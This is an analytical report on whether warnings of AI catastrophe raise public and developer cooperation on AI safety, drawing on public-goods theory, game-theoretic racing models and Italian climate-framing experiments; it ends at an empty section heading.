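# How warnings of AI catastrophe affect public support for AI safety and what developers contribute to it

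## What the question is and how it can be measured

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Some people who do this work, and some who run AI companies, warn that the harm could be catastrophic. In 2023 the heads of several leading companies signed a one-sentence statement that named human extinction as a risk. People issue such warnings partly to get the public to press for rules and give money, and to get developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models) to spend more on safety and take fewer risks.

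The claim under test is that a warning of disaster can make people worry and donate more without making them more willing to cooperate, that is, to make a sacrifice that works only if enough others make it too. The claim comes from climate research. *We care, but delegate* (Capezzone, Conzo and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this pattern in two Italian experiments. They are the closest controlled test of the whole pattern, but they did not involve AI, so it is unclear how far the result carries over.

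### AI safety as a public good

A public good is something that benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. Economists apply two tests: one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can shut others out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies these tests to international examples. An oil reserve fails both. Ocean fish are open to all but can run out. A satellite network can serve another user without loss, but its owner can refuse service. A stable climate passes both tests, and so does a low risk of AI catastrophe, since preventing a disaster also protects firms that did nothing to prevent it. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that markets may supply too little safety because the careful firm pays for a benefit that others share.

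Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list three ordinary reasons for companies to make safe products: customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages, and regulators impose penalties. These reasons weaken when the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Their example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. A failure could have hurt not only the people in the car but also pedestrians and other drivers, whose safety the buyer had not paid for. A large share of the victims of a major AI disaster would also be people who had not bought the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that private incentives are weaker still when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Askell and colleagues also point out in a footnote that a company cannot pay out more than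 it has, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

Not all safety work fits the public-good description. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it has reason to pay for safer behaviour whatever its rivals do. In Tsoy's mathematical model, competition among such firms generally pushes their safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. The company that supplies the underlying model may still spend too little, because its safety training helps every customer and it cannot collect the full value in fees. Tsoy limits the analysis to lower-impact errors and expressly excludes catastrophic risks, which is roughly where the public-good description starts to apply. A developer gains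 more from fixing a failure alone when customers can plainly see that failure in their own use of the product.

A second complication, noted by Blomquist and colleagues, is that some safety techniques also make AI systems more capable, and countries may want to keep them to themselves even where sharing them would make everyone safer. The technique is then private property, although the reduction in risk is a public good. Both complications affect measurement, because a developer's "safety budget" may include work that customers would have paid for anyway. A larger budget is therefore weak evidence that the company is contributing more to a shared goal.

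### Support, giving and cooperation

People who discuss the effect of warnings often run together three outcomes that need separate measurement.

Stated support is the kind that requires the least of people. In a poll that accompanies *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a campaign text, 83 per cent of respondents agreed that powerful AI systems must have mechanisms that let human operators shut them down promptly. Respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree. Neither does a chief executive who tells a legislature that AI needs regulation, at least until lawmakers propose a bill that would bind the company.

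Unilateral giving means a donation or payment whose effect does not depend on what other participants choose. A citizen might send $50 to a charity that funds safety research, or a developer might make a grant to a university laboratory. Other people can benefit from that research without paying, so the donor is still supplying a public good. But the $50 buys the same amount of research whether or not others give, so the donor does not need to guess what they will do.

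Cooperation means taking on a burden for a shared goal that is reached only if enough others do the same. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page of the campaign If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, provides an unusually clear example for citizens. The campaigners ask readers to pledge to march in Washington for a treaty banning artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it because, the campaigners explain, a large march can be powerful but a small one "can send the wrong message". The page gives an undated count of 1,056 pledges, about one per cent of the target. This count can't show whether warnings of catastrophe affect support, because the page doesn't give its number of readers and there is no comparison group that read a milder version. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that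 wants an international pause on frontier AI, asks its supporters to make the same pledge and to contact their representatives. Unlike the pledge, a letter to a representative may do a little good by itself.

The central example for developers is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and the world may be little safer if they continue at full speed. In July 2026, protesters in San Francisco addressed this problem by demanding that the head of every major AI laboratory commit publicly to a pause if every other major laboratory credibly does the same (Sloan 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*).

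Askell and colleagues count a company as cooperating if it keeps its investment in responsible development at some acceptable level, even if it competes as hard as it likes on everything else.

### Why people hold back

Free-riding is enjoying a public good without contributing to it. *Preschoolers are sensitive to free riding in a public goods game* gives the example of German public television, which households are supposed to pay a fee for but can watch without paying. Experimenters reproduce this temptation with money. *The determinants of trust* describes a game that representative samples in six OECD countries played. Four people receive 10 units each and choose how much to put into a joint project. The experimenters multiply the total by 1.6 and divide it equally among the four, so each unit a player puts in is worth 1.6 to the group but returns only 0.4 to the player. If everyone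 contributes everything, all four finish with 16 units. If nobody contributes, they finish with 10. If one person keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that person finishes with 22.

The same problem can arise within an industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could devastate the whole industry, yet each developer gains by cutting corners while most of the harm falls on its competitors. This argument is weaker where customers notice and reward safety, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) acknowledges when it describes developers as free-riding on one another's safety-enhancing training data.

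Selfishness is only part of the explanation. In the four-person game, someone who contributes all 10 units while the others give nothing finishes with 4, so even a generous player has reason to wonder what the others will do. Economists use the term "strategic uncertainty" for not knowing how the other people or firms involved will act. It matters because many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they expect others to contribute more. Researchers can measure this tendency by asking each player how much he or she would put in if the others gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 units, then calculating how steeply the answers rise. A slope of one means that the player matches the others unit for unit, while a slope of zero means that the others' contributions make no difference.

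A group of conditional cooperators can look exactly like a group of free-riders, because each gives little when they expect little from the rest. *Positive interactions may decrease cooperation in social dilemma experiments* likens such people to a reservoir of cooperation that others' behaviour could release. A warning may therefore fail to raise contributions because it did not move the audience, or because it did but people still doubted that others would contribute. To separate these cases, researchers also ask about personal normative beliefs (what a person thinks people ought to contribute) and empirical expectations (what the person thinks others will contribute). If only the normative beliefs rise, the warning has changed what people think is right but not what they expect others to do.

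Someone in that position may delegate, leaving a shared problem to a regulator, government or other organisation instead of acting themselves. Delegation can be an excuse, but it can also be sensible, because an enforceable rule that binds everybody spares each person or firm from having to trust the rest. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita argues that a company may back industry-wide rules because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Support for regulation is therefore hard to classify. A voter who favours a law that would raise her own costs may be willing to pay if everyone else does, but still refuse to go first. A warning could increase support for such laws without changing voluntary cooperation.

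The experiment closest to the disaster case is the collective-risk game, in which a group loses its money with a known or unknown probability unless its members together contribute a target amount. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a version in which six people start with €40 each and contribute over ten rounds towards a target of €120, or €20 each if they share it equally. If they reach the target, they keep whatever they did not contribute. If they fall short, they lose it with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the session.

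The fixed target came from climate policy, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* compares it with the goal of holding warming to 1.5°C. AI safety has no agreed equivalent, and nobody knows how much caution, from how many developers, would be enough.

### Changing the danger and changing its description

The rules of the collective-risk game set the actual chance of loss. A player who keeps the full €40 in a group that misses its target takes home an average of €36 when the risk of loss is 10 per cent and €4 when it is 90 per cent. If players contribute more at the higher risk, they are responding to a worse bet. Because the experimenter has changed the danger itself, the result does not show whether a campaigner's more alarming leaflet would work.

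To test the effect of a message about a danger, researchers must keep the danger constant while changing how it is described. The message examined here is catastrophic risk framing, which means describing AI mainly by its possible large-scale disasters, including human extinction, when the same facts would support another presentation. In their laboratory study, Capezzone and colleagues varied the video that participants watched separately from the probability of loss in the game.

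Outside the laboratory, the effect of a warning's framing is hard to separate from the effect of its information, because a warning usually tells people something new about the danger while describing it in frightening words. An experiment that compares a warning with no message measures both effects together. To isolate the framing, the experiment has to give the comparison group a calmer account of the same facts. A real accident is even harder to interpret, because it gives people evidence about the danger and prompts many alarming descriptions in the same week.

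### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models show what would follow from stated incentives. For example, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, work out when firms would keep racing towards human-level AI even though they expect to end up worse off. Such a model can establish that ordinary self-interest is enough to produce a race, but not that actual companies behave that way. Askell and colleagues assume for much of their analysis that companies seek only profit, though they say they do not find this plausible and caution that the assumption can be self-fulfilling.

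Experiments with money show what people do when a choice costs them money, and the experimenter can change one condition at a time. But they don't closely resemble real decisions about AI, because the stakes are a few euros, the players are often students, and most of the games concern climate or no topic at all. Some researchers make the games more relevant by asking participants to play AI developers, but these participants have no investors to answer to and no product to launch.

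Survey experiments assign different messages to people at random, so a difference between the groups is an effect of the message. They usually record what people say within minutes of reading it. Unless the survey also includes a choice that requires a sacrifice and depends on other people, it measures only concern and stated support. Ordinary polls, which lack random assignment, are useful for learning how many people hold a view and whether that number is changing, but they are poor evidence of why. The wording of a question can also change the answers a good deal.

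Company records cover what developers promised, what they spent, when they delayed a model and what they asked governments to do. They are the only evidence here in which the stakes are real, but they have no control group. A developer that slows down after a public warning may have done so because of the warning, an accident, a threatened law or a product that was not ready, and the company usually decides which of these the public hears about.

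## What theory predicts when people or firms face a shared disaster

### The collective-risk experiment

In the climate game of Milinski and colleagues, six players with €40 each had to contribute a total of €120 or face a 10, 50 or 90 per cent risk of losing what they had left. Players could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds, so giving €2 every time amounted to a fair share. The money from successful groups paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the 90 per cent version.

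Ten groups played at each level of risk. At 90 per cent, five groups reached the target and the other five narrowly missed it. At 50 per cent one group succeeded, and at 10 per cent none did. Milinski and colleagues concluded that, where the risk is high, one way to ease the dilemma is to convince people that investing too little will very probably cost them a lot of money. This implies that a warning should help.

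The payoffs alone explain much of the pattern. If everyone gives a fair share, each player is certain to keep €20. If nobody gives, each player keeps an average of €36 at 10 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €4 at 90 per cent. Players who cared only about money therefore had no reason to aim for the target at 10 per cent, and at 50 per cent they gained nothing on average by reaching it. Reaching it was clearly worth the money only at 90 per cent, and half of the ten groups in that condition still failed. Ten groups is a small sample, so the true success rate could be well above or below a half. But the players in that condition knew the danger was severe, so ignorance of it can't be why five groups missed the target.

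### When giving pays

A simpler version of the game shows what else a player needs to believe. It has one round, and each of the six players gives either €20 or nothing without knowing what the others will do. The group now reaches the €120 target only if all six give. Let p be the chance of loss if the group misses the target, and let q be one player's estimate of the chance that all five others give.

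A player who gives keeps the remaining €20 for certain if the others also give, and keeps it with probability 1 − p if they don't. On average that comes to 20 × [q + (1 − q)(1 − p)] euros. A player who gives nothing makes failure certain and expects 40 × (1 − p) euros. Giving is the better choice when

q > (1 − p)/p.

When p is 0.7, giving yields more than not giving only if the player thinks there is more than a 43 per cent chance that all five others will give. The threshold falls to 11 per cent when p is 0.9. It is 100 per cent when p is 0.5, so giving never yields more. If the others decide independently, the player must think each of them at least 84 per cent likely to give when p is 0.7, and 64 per cent when p is 0.9.

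So a warning that raises p makes giving easier to justify, as long as q doesn't change. Suppose a player initially believes that p is 70 per cent and q is 50 per cent. Giving is worth €13 on average and keeping the money is worth €12, so the player gives. A warning then convinces the player that p is 90 per cent. If q stayed at 50 per cent, giving would be worth €11 and keeping the money €4, so the player would still give. But if the warning also lowers the player's estimate of q to 10 per cent, giving is worth only €3.80 and keeping the money is still worth €4, so the player stops giving.

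If the other players decide independently, q falls from 50 to 10 per cent when confidence in each of them falls only from 87 to 63 per cent. A message that stresses how little anyone is doing could plausibly have that effect. A public warning might instead raise confidence, because each player can work out that the others have heard it too and that their requirement has also fallen. The arithmetic doesn't show which of these would happen.

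A donation has no such threshold, because its effect doesn't depend on what others give. The same warning could therefore lead someone to give more to a safety charity and less in the game, without inconsistency or bad faith. Donations can also fall if a warning makes disaster seem too certain for money to prevent.

At every value of p, universal refusal is an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no player gains by changing alone. If the other five players give nothing, a lone contribution of €20 leaves the group €100 short and halves what the contributor might keep. Even at p = 1, a player loses everything either way and so has no reason to switch. Above p = 0.5, there is a second equilibrium in which everyone gives. A warning can make that outcome more attractive and easier to reach, but it can't remove the equilibrium in which nobody gives.

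All of this assumes a known target, and *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that cooperation collapses when people are unsure where the target lies. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, analysed games in which the risk can fall along any curve as contributions rise. They found that the shape of the curve strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible.

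The effect of expectations depends on how contributions reduce the risk. Suppose the six-player game is changed so that each €20 reduces the risk by the same amount, from 90 per cent when nobody gives to zero when everybody does. A player who expects no one else to give now does better by giving, ending up with €5 on average instead of €4. But a player who expects exactly one other person to give does better by keeping the money, with an average of €10 instead of €8. In this version, expecting others to give can be a reason not to, so a warning that lowered that expectation could raise contributions. Since nobody knows how the risk of an AI catastrophe responds to each developer's caution, we can't tell from theory alone whether expecting others to be cautious would make a developer more or less cautious.

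### Voluntary norms for AI research

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) use a similar game to ask whether voluntary AI ethics guidelines can work without enforcement. One survey had already found 84 such documents. The model has 100 researchers in groups of up to 20, such as a laboratory or a university department. A researcher who follows a norm gives up a fraction c of an initial endowment. If too few members of the group follow it, everyone in the group loses a fraction m of the endowment with probability r.

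LaCroix and Mohseni define r and m as the perceived probability and perceived size of the harm, so their model is unusually relevant to warnings, which can change perceptions without changing the danger. Only the product of r and m affects the payoffs, so a 10 per cent chance of losing everything has the same effect as a certain loss of a tenth. In this model, warning of AI's worst possible outcome would have no more effect than warning of a milder one if listeners judged the worst outcome proportionally less likely.

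A researcher's choice changes the group's fate only when the group would otherwise be exactly one person short. In a single encounter, following the norm therefore leaves the researcher better off when the chance of being decisive exceeds c/(rm). With a cost of 1 per cent and a perceived expected loss of 50 per cent, the chance has to exceed 2 per cent. As with the condition on q, a greater perceived danger lowers the required chance but does not remove the requirement.

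The researchers in the model copy each other rather than work any of this out. At each step, one researcher compares payoffs with a randomly chosen colleague, and is more likely to copy the colleague's behaviour the better that colleague is doing. Occasionally, a researcher switches behaviour at random. LaCroix and Mohseni calculate that under many settings the population spends most of its time near the state in which nobody follows the norm. Under others, a stable mixture of followers and non-followers appears, and everyone tends towards following the norm only in rare cases. Even when following the norm reduces a researcher's payoff very little, its adoption isn't guaranteed.

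In the model, cooperation always becomes more likely as perceived danger rises and less likely as the group grows. A researcher working alone decides the outcome, but one person in a very large group has almost no effect on it and still saves just as much by ignoring the norm. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend starting with small groups, low costs and modest norms rather than a single global code.

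LaCroix and Mohseni also suggest that overstating the consequences of failure may do less harm than understating them, since cooperating needlessly is less harmful than failing to cooperate when it matters. It is hard to put much weight on this as advice to campaigners, because in the model an exaggerated warning never reduces the speaker's credibility or changes what a researcher expects of colleagues. Those expectations were the whole source of trouble in the six-player example. Learning by imitation is also an odd assumption here, because people would have to copy whoever did better at avoiding a disaster that has not yet happened. LaCroix and Mohseni describe the results as tentative hypotheses to combine with evidence.

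### Two firms that can slow down

Companies that race to build AI make many decisions over time and can watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh model both features in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), published amid that September's public calls for pacing. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe speed without a government forcing them to.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development from zero (a pause) to one (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so it can stay level but never fall. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between zero and one, whatever the firms do. The threshold stands for things like the state of research on controlling AI and the readiness of institutions.

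The risk of disaster depends on the more capable firm. There is no risk while that firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can happen at any moment, with a chance per unit of time called the hazard. The hazard may jump as soon as the firm crosses the threshold and may keep rising as the firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the risk immediately, because existing systems remain unsafe until safety catches up.

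Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Both firms therefore earn more if they advance together, and each would lose profits from a permanent pause as well as from a disaster. Firms discount later profits at a rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms go at full speed forever. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may run ahead for a time but eventually waits for its rival or for the safety threshold. Once both firms are level with the threshold, they advance at speed g, the fastest that safety allows.

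The comparison is easiest when the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. Start with two equal firms on the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) with no risk, and each firm's future is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)] for every unit of its current profit. If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard acts like extra discounting, and the future is worth 1/[r + λ − (α − β)]. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

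λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth in profit that both firms give up by slowing from full speed to g. The cutoff is higher for a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing. A leader in that position gives up (1 − g)α of growth in its own profit, and its rival's progress still hurts it as much as before, so slowing down is worthwhile only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

These two cutoffs divide the model into three regions. The table shows the regions for α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which Fudenberg and Koh use in one of their illustrations. With these values, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

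| Hazard λ | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

When the hazard rises with the gap, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the rising hazard. These cutoffs assume that firms' strategies depend only on the current state of the race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that even if firms can reward or punish past conduct, when risk is low and firms discount the future heavily enough, they race forever in every equilibrium that starts with the two level on the threshold.

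Both firms in this model know the hazard, so a warning would have to work by changing their estimate of it. Suppose a warning raises that estimate from 0.3, where both firms want to race, to 0.9, where each would prefer that both pace. Each firm will still race if it expects its rival to, so the race continues even though neither firm wants it. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 per unit of initial profit if it races from the start, but 0.3396 if it slows until its racing rival draws level and then races again.

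Above the upper cutoff, the result differs from that of the six-player game, where everyone refusing to contribute remained an equilibrium at any level of danger because one contributor achieved nothing without the other five. In this model, the leader alone determines how far the frontier is above the threshold, so for a while it can make both firms safer by slowing down. How well this describes the AI industry depends on whether one company is clearly ahead. When two firms are level, neither can lower the danger alone, because the other still sets the frontier.

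Faster safety progress helps pacing because firms give up less growth. But in the version where the hazard rises steadily with the gap, a race is still possible even when safety progresses at close to the maximum speed. If safety starts far enough behind, the wait for it to catch up is so long and dangerous that even firms following the pacing pattern keep racing. A late warning could therefore convince both firms of the danger without slowing them.

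### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Firms in the basic model see each other's capabilities immediately. In practice, a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay L between building a capability and deploying it, and assume that rivals can't see the capability until it is deployed.

A firm that secretly abandons pacing can now race for a period L before its rival responds. This gives it a lead of L(1 − g), which the rival can't recover if both race from then on. Firms keep pacing because they fear that cheating will start a race, and this fear weakens as the cheat's head start grows.

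At a low hazard, pacing fails however short the delay. Above the upper cutoff it works at any delay, and in between it works only up to a maximum delay. With a constant hazard and the other values from the table, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum of about 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9 and about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. The time units are arbitrary, but the sevenfold difference shows that firms convinced of a serious danger can tolerate much more secrecy than firms that think the danger is moderate. But a warning may have little effect on two firms that can't observe each other, even if it changes their beliefs a lot. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the company.

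### Models in which competition defeats caution

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives much less reason to expect restraint. In its model, two or more players each choose how loosely to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful in a contest for a prize, but it destroys everyone if the loosest choice exceeds a critical level that nobody knows in advance.

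If the other players have removed all their restrictions, a player that keeps its own lowers its chance of winning without lowering the chance of disaster. Removing all restrictions is therefore always an equilibrium, just as giving nothing was in the six-player game. Safer equilibria may also exist. In every equilibrium without randomised choices, all players choose the same level of restriction, and whether a given level is an equilibrium depends only on the player who most wants to win relative to surviving.

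The risk of disaster can be high even when both players care much more about avoiding it than about winning. Suppose both consider disaster ten times as bad as winning is good, and the risk rises linearly as restrictions loosen. By Polborn's formula, the chance of disaster in the safest equilibrium is about 7 per cent if technology that is 10 per cent stronger wins 57 per cent of the time, and about 42 per cent if it wins 95 per cent of the time. If a small advantage makes winning likely enough, the only equilibrium is total recklessness.

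In this straight-line example, players who believe that each loosening has become twice as dangerous loosen half as far. If the danger really has doubled, the chance of disaster stays the same. If a warning has changed only their belief, the actual chance of disaster halves. A warning can therefore reduce the risk in Polborn's model, provided that the players settle on the safest equilibrium. But by the same reasoning that makes the most eager competitor decisive, a warning that frightens everyone except that competitor may change nothing.

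In the Chicago model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves their chance of building human-level AI first. When the same industry resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the conditional risk of doom rises. Firms keep racing at an expected loss only when the market exceeds a critical size. Co-author Wioletta Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago account that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Telling such a firm that everyone can expect to lose from the race wouldn't stop it, because it already knows that.

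Polborn co-wrote the Chicago study, but the two models differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. In his own model, risk is highest with two rivals, at least when players would not accept an even chance of disaster for the prize. With ten players, the 42 per cent in the example falls to 21 per cent. An extra rival makes it less likely that a small loosening will decide who wins, and loosening carries no direct penalty. In the Chicago model, an extra firm shifts a limited pool of money and talent towards speed. A policymaker who wanted to reduce risk by merging AI companies would need to know which model is more realistic, and neither model can establish that.

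Polborn's results differ from Fudenberg and Koh's mostly because of timing. Polborn's players choose once, simultaneously, so none can reward another's restraint or respond to a breach. He notes that if they moved in sequence, only the best equilibrium would remain. Fudenberg and Koh's firms adjust continuously and earn profits throughout, so each has an income to protect. A race for a single decisive prize removes much of that reason to wait. Tan's *The Suicide Region* also treats the US-China contest as a race to move first, to explain why both countries accelerate investment when ordinary investment theory would predict delay under such uncertainty.

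In the Chicago model of a competitive race, if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may benefit. A public warning does not commit a firm to anything, so a chief executive could repeat one for years without changing rivals' expectations.

### When weak rules lower safety

A regulator might bind firms that can't bind themselves. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule aimed at the wrong company can make matters worse. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and chooses how safe to make it. A specialist company then adapts the system for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

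In the simplest numerical case, with an equal split of revenue, each company contributes 0.25 units of safety and the product reaches 0.5. A regulator then requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. Because the specialist must meet the standard regardless, the developer cuts its own contribution to zero. The specialist contributes the full 0.49 and barely breaks even. Safety falls slightly, while the developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245.

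Laufer and colleagues prove that in this type of game, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue, there is always some weak standard for the specialist that reduces safety. The reduction may be small, but the developer's withdrawal from safety work is strikingly complete once the specialist is legally required to finish it.

A rule that covers both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, which is more than either earned without regulation. They could not reach this outcome by agreement alone, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by investing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

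Their model contains no shared disaster, and its two companies are partners rather than rivals. It therefore applies most directly to ordinary product safety, where the developer can count on the specialist to repair what it neglects. Two competing developers under a common rule would have no such partner. They would still have reason to care where the standard is set, because a rule that binds only the firms already inclined to be careful would let Polborn's most reckless player determine the risk for everyone.

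## Experiments on warnings, donations and group contributions

Theory leaves open whether a warning makes people expect more or less of each other. Capezzone and colleagues tested this experimentally. They showed people a short video about climate disasters and recorded how much the viewers gave to charity, how much they contributed in a collective-risk game, how much they thought players should contribute, and how much they expected others to contribute. Like the other experiments described here, this one concerned a danger other than AI, so applying any of the findings below to AI is an extrapolation.

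### The videos and the two tasks

The team ran one study online and another in a laboratory at the University of Turin. A polling company recruited a representative sample of Italians for the online study, and the analysis covers 693 of them. They received a flat €3.30, so their choices cost them nothing. The laboratory study covers 451 students who played for real money in early 2024. The students leaned left and were already more aware of environmental problems than the general public.

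The three-and-a-half-minute disaster video opened with footage of the Marmolada glacier collapsing in July 2022 and explained how human activity changes the climate. It then covered drought in Piedmont, floods in Emilia-Romagna and spreading desert conditions across Italy, and ended by asking viewers to picture where these trends would lead. A migration video had the same opening but replaced the disasters with the argument that climate change would push more people from Africa to Europe. Some online participants saw a longer video that combined the two. The control group watched a video about the Earth's motion.

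Online, each participant played one round of the six-player climate game with imaginary money. An urn containing an unknown mix of white and orange balls represented the chance of loss. Participants then divided an imaginary €120 from the common pool among five causes: blood cancer research, Médecins Sans Frontières, a migrants' organisation, an environmental organisation and an animal protection group. Capezzone and colleagues call this a donation, but participants had to allocate all the money and could keep none of it, so the task measures which causes they favoured, not how much they would sacrifice for them.

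The laboratory donations involved real money. Each student received €15 and chose how much to give to Greenpeace. The students then played ten rounds of the game in groups of four, with new partners each time. Each student had a new €15 in every round, and the group needed €30 in the pool to protect whatever its members had kept. If the pool fell short, they lost their savings with a probability of either 10 or 90 per cent, which they knew in advance. The team paid out either the donation task or one round of the game, chosen at random, so a generous donation didn't leave a student with less to play with. Money in the pool went to climate research, so contributing was also partly a donation.

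### What the disaster video changed

The table shows the effect of the disaster video compared with the control video, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's choices vary. If donations followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.24 would mean that the average viewer of the disaster video gave more than about 60 per cent of the people in the control group. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors in an appendix that Capezzone and colleagues published in July 2025. The laboratory figures for the game come from the version with a 90 per cent risk.

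| Outcome | Online study | Laboratory study |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to an environmental cause | 0.51 (0.29 to 0.73) | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.46) |
| What people ought to contribute | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.41) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.58) |
| What others will contribute | 0.17 (−0.03 to 0.37) | 0.08 (−0.16 to 0.32) |
| The participant's own contribution | 0.05 (−0.16 to 0.26) | 0.10 (−0.11 to 0.31) |

The disaster video also raised online participants' concern about the environment by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. In the laboratory game with a 10 per cent risk, the video had no clear effect on contributions, normative beliefs or expectations.

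The team tested so many outcomes that a few would have passed the usual significance threshold by luck. They therefore applied the Romano-Wolf correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. In the online study, the shift of money towards the environmental cause remains clearly significant after the correction, but the rise in normative beliefs is no longer significant, as its p-value increases from 0.047 to 0.29.

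Capezzone and colleagues report that the laboratory study's donation and normative-belief results remain significant after correction for multiple testing. Such a correction should normally raise p-values, but here it lowers them, from 0.036 to 0.018 for the donation and from 0.038 to 0.018 for the normative belief. The corrected table also lists 3,730 observations for the donation, although only 373 students are in that analysis. This suggests that the correction was run on a file that repeated each donation for all ten rounds of the game. The uncorrected values are so close to 0.05 that it is hard to be confident either result would pass a stricter check.

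### How much the missing effect on contributions means

The finding that contributions did not change is less certain than the paper's title implies. In the laboratory game at 90 per cent risk, the data are compatible with anything from a small fall in contributions to a rise of 0.31 standard deviations. That range includes 0.24, the size of the effect on donations. The video probably did affect donations in the laboratory, but the results don't show that it affected them more than it affected contributions.

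The contrast is much larger in the online study, at 0.51 against 0.05, but both choices in that study were hypothetical and the donation involved no sacrifice. This makes its measure of giving the weaker one, and the contrast found with the better measure could be due to chance.

The laboratory results are probably less certain than the table suggests. Everyone in a session watched the same video, and there were only 24 sessions, or about eight per video if the team divided them evenly. Students in the same session also played against each other, so one session with unusually low contributions could pull down the average for its video. The estimates for the game account for repeated choices by the same student but not for similarities among students in the same session.

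Another difficulty is that neither video could change the odds in the game. In the laboratory, the researchers announced the risk, so the (1 − p)/p threshold for giving was the same whichever video students watched. Online, participants had to guess the odds, but the videos didn't change their guesses. A player who cared only about money therefore had no reason to respond to the disaster video. The video could raise contributions only by changing what players felt they owed or what they expected of each other.

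A warning about AI differs in that it concerns the same danger that cooperation would reduce. Someone who comes to believe that an AI catastrophe is likely has a new reason to support joint action, even out of pure self-interest. The Italian design excludes this motive, so it may understate how much a convincing warning could increase cooperation.

### Why students might have held back

Capezzone and colleagues think people held back because they feared others would free-ride, but the evidence for this is indirect. The disaster video seems to have raised students' idea of what people should do, while their average expectation of what others would do stayed roughly the same. That fits conditional cooperation, but the results would also fit if students gave a more virtuous answer to an unpaid question and then played as they would have without the video.

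One subgroup result does favour the first explanation. Among students who used social media relatively little, the disaster video raised both their contributions and their expectations of other players. This is how conditional cooperators should behave, but the team compared many subgroups, so one such result could easily be due to chance.

The laboratory team also measured the ratio of testosterone to cortisol in saliva, because some researchers link a low ratio to fear and avoidance. They describe a fall in this ratio after the disaster video and interpret it as a "flight" response. However, the regression table in the July 2025 appendix shows that the ratio rose in both groups, by about 0.05 standard deviations in the control group and 0.03 in the disaster group. The video therefore reduced the rise by only about 0.02 standard deviations. Capezzone and colleagues say they do not mean this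 as proof that hormones caused anyone's choices, and an effect this small would be weak evidence of that anyway.

The way people misjudge odds doesn't explain what happened in the game either. People tend to treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller, and the researchers measured this tendency with lotteries in which students could lose money. Students judged the odds better in the laboratory than in a survey a few weeks earlier, but those who had seen the disaster video improved less. An index of sensitivity to probability rose by 0.15 in their group and by 0.23 in the control group. However, the index had almost no correlation with contributions (about −0.03).

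### Whether people were delegating

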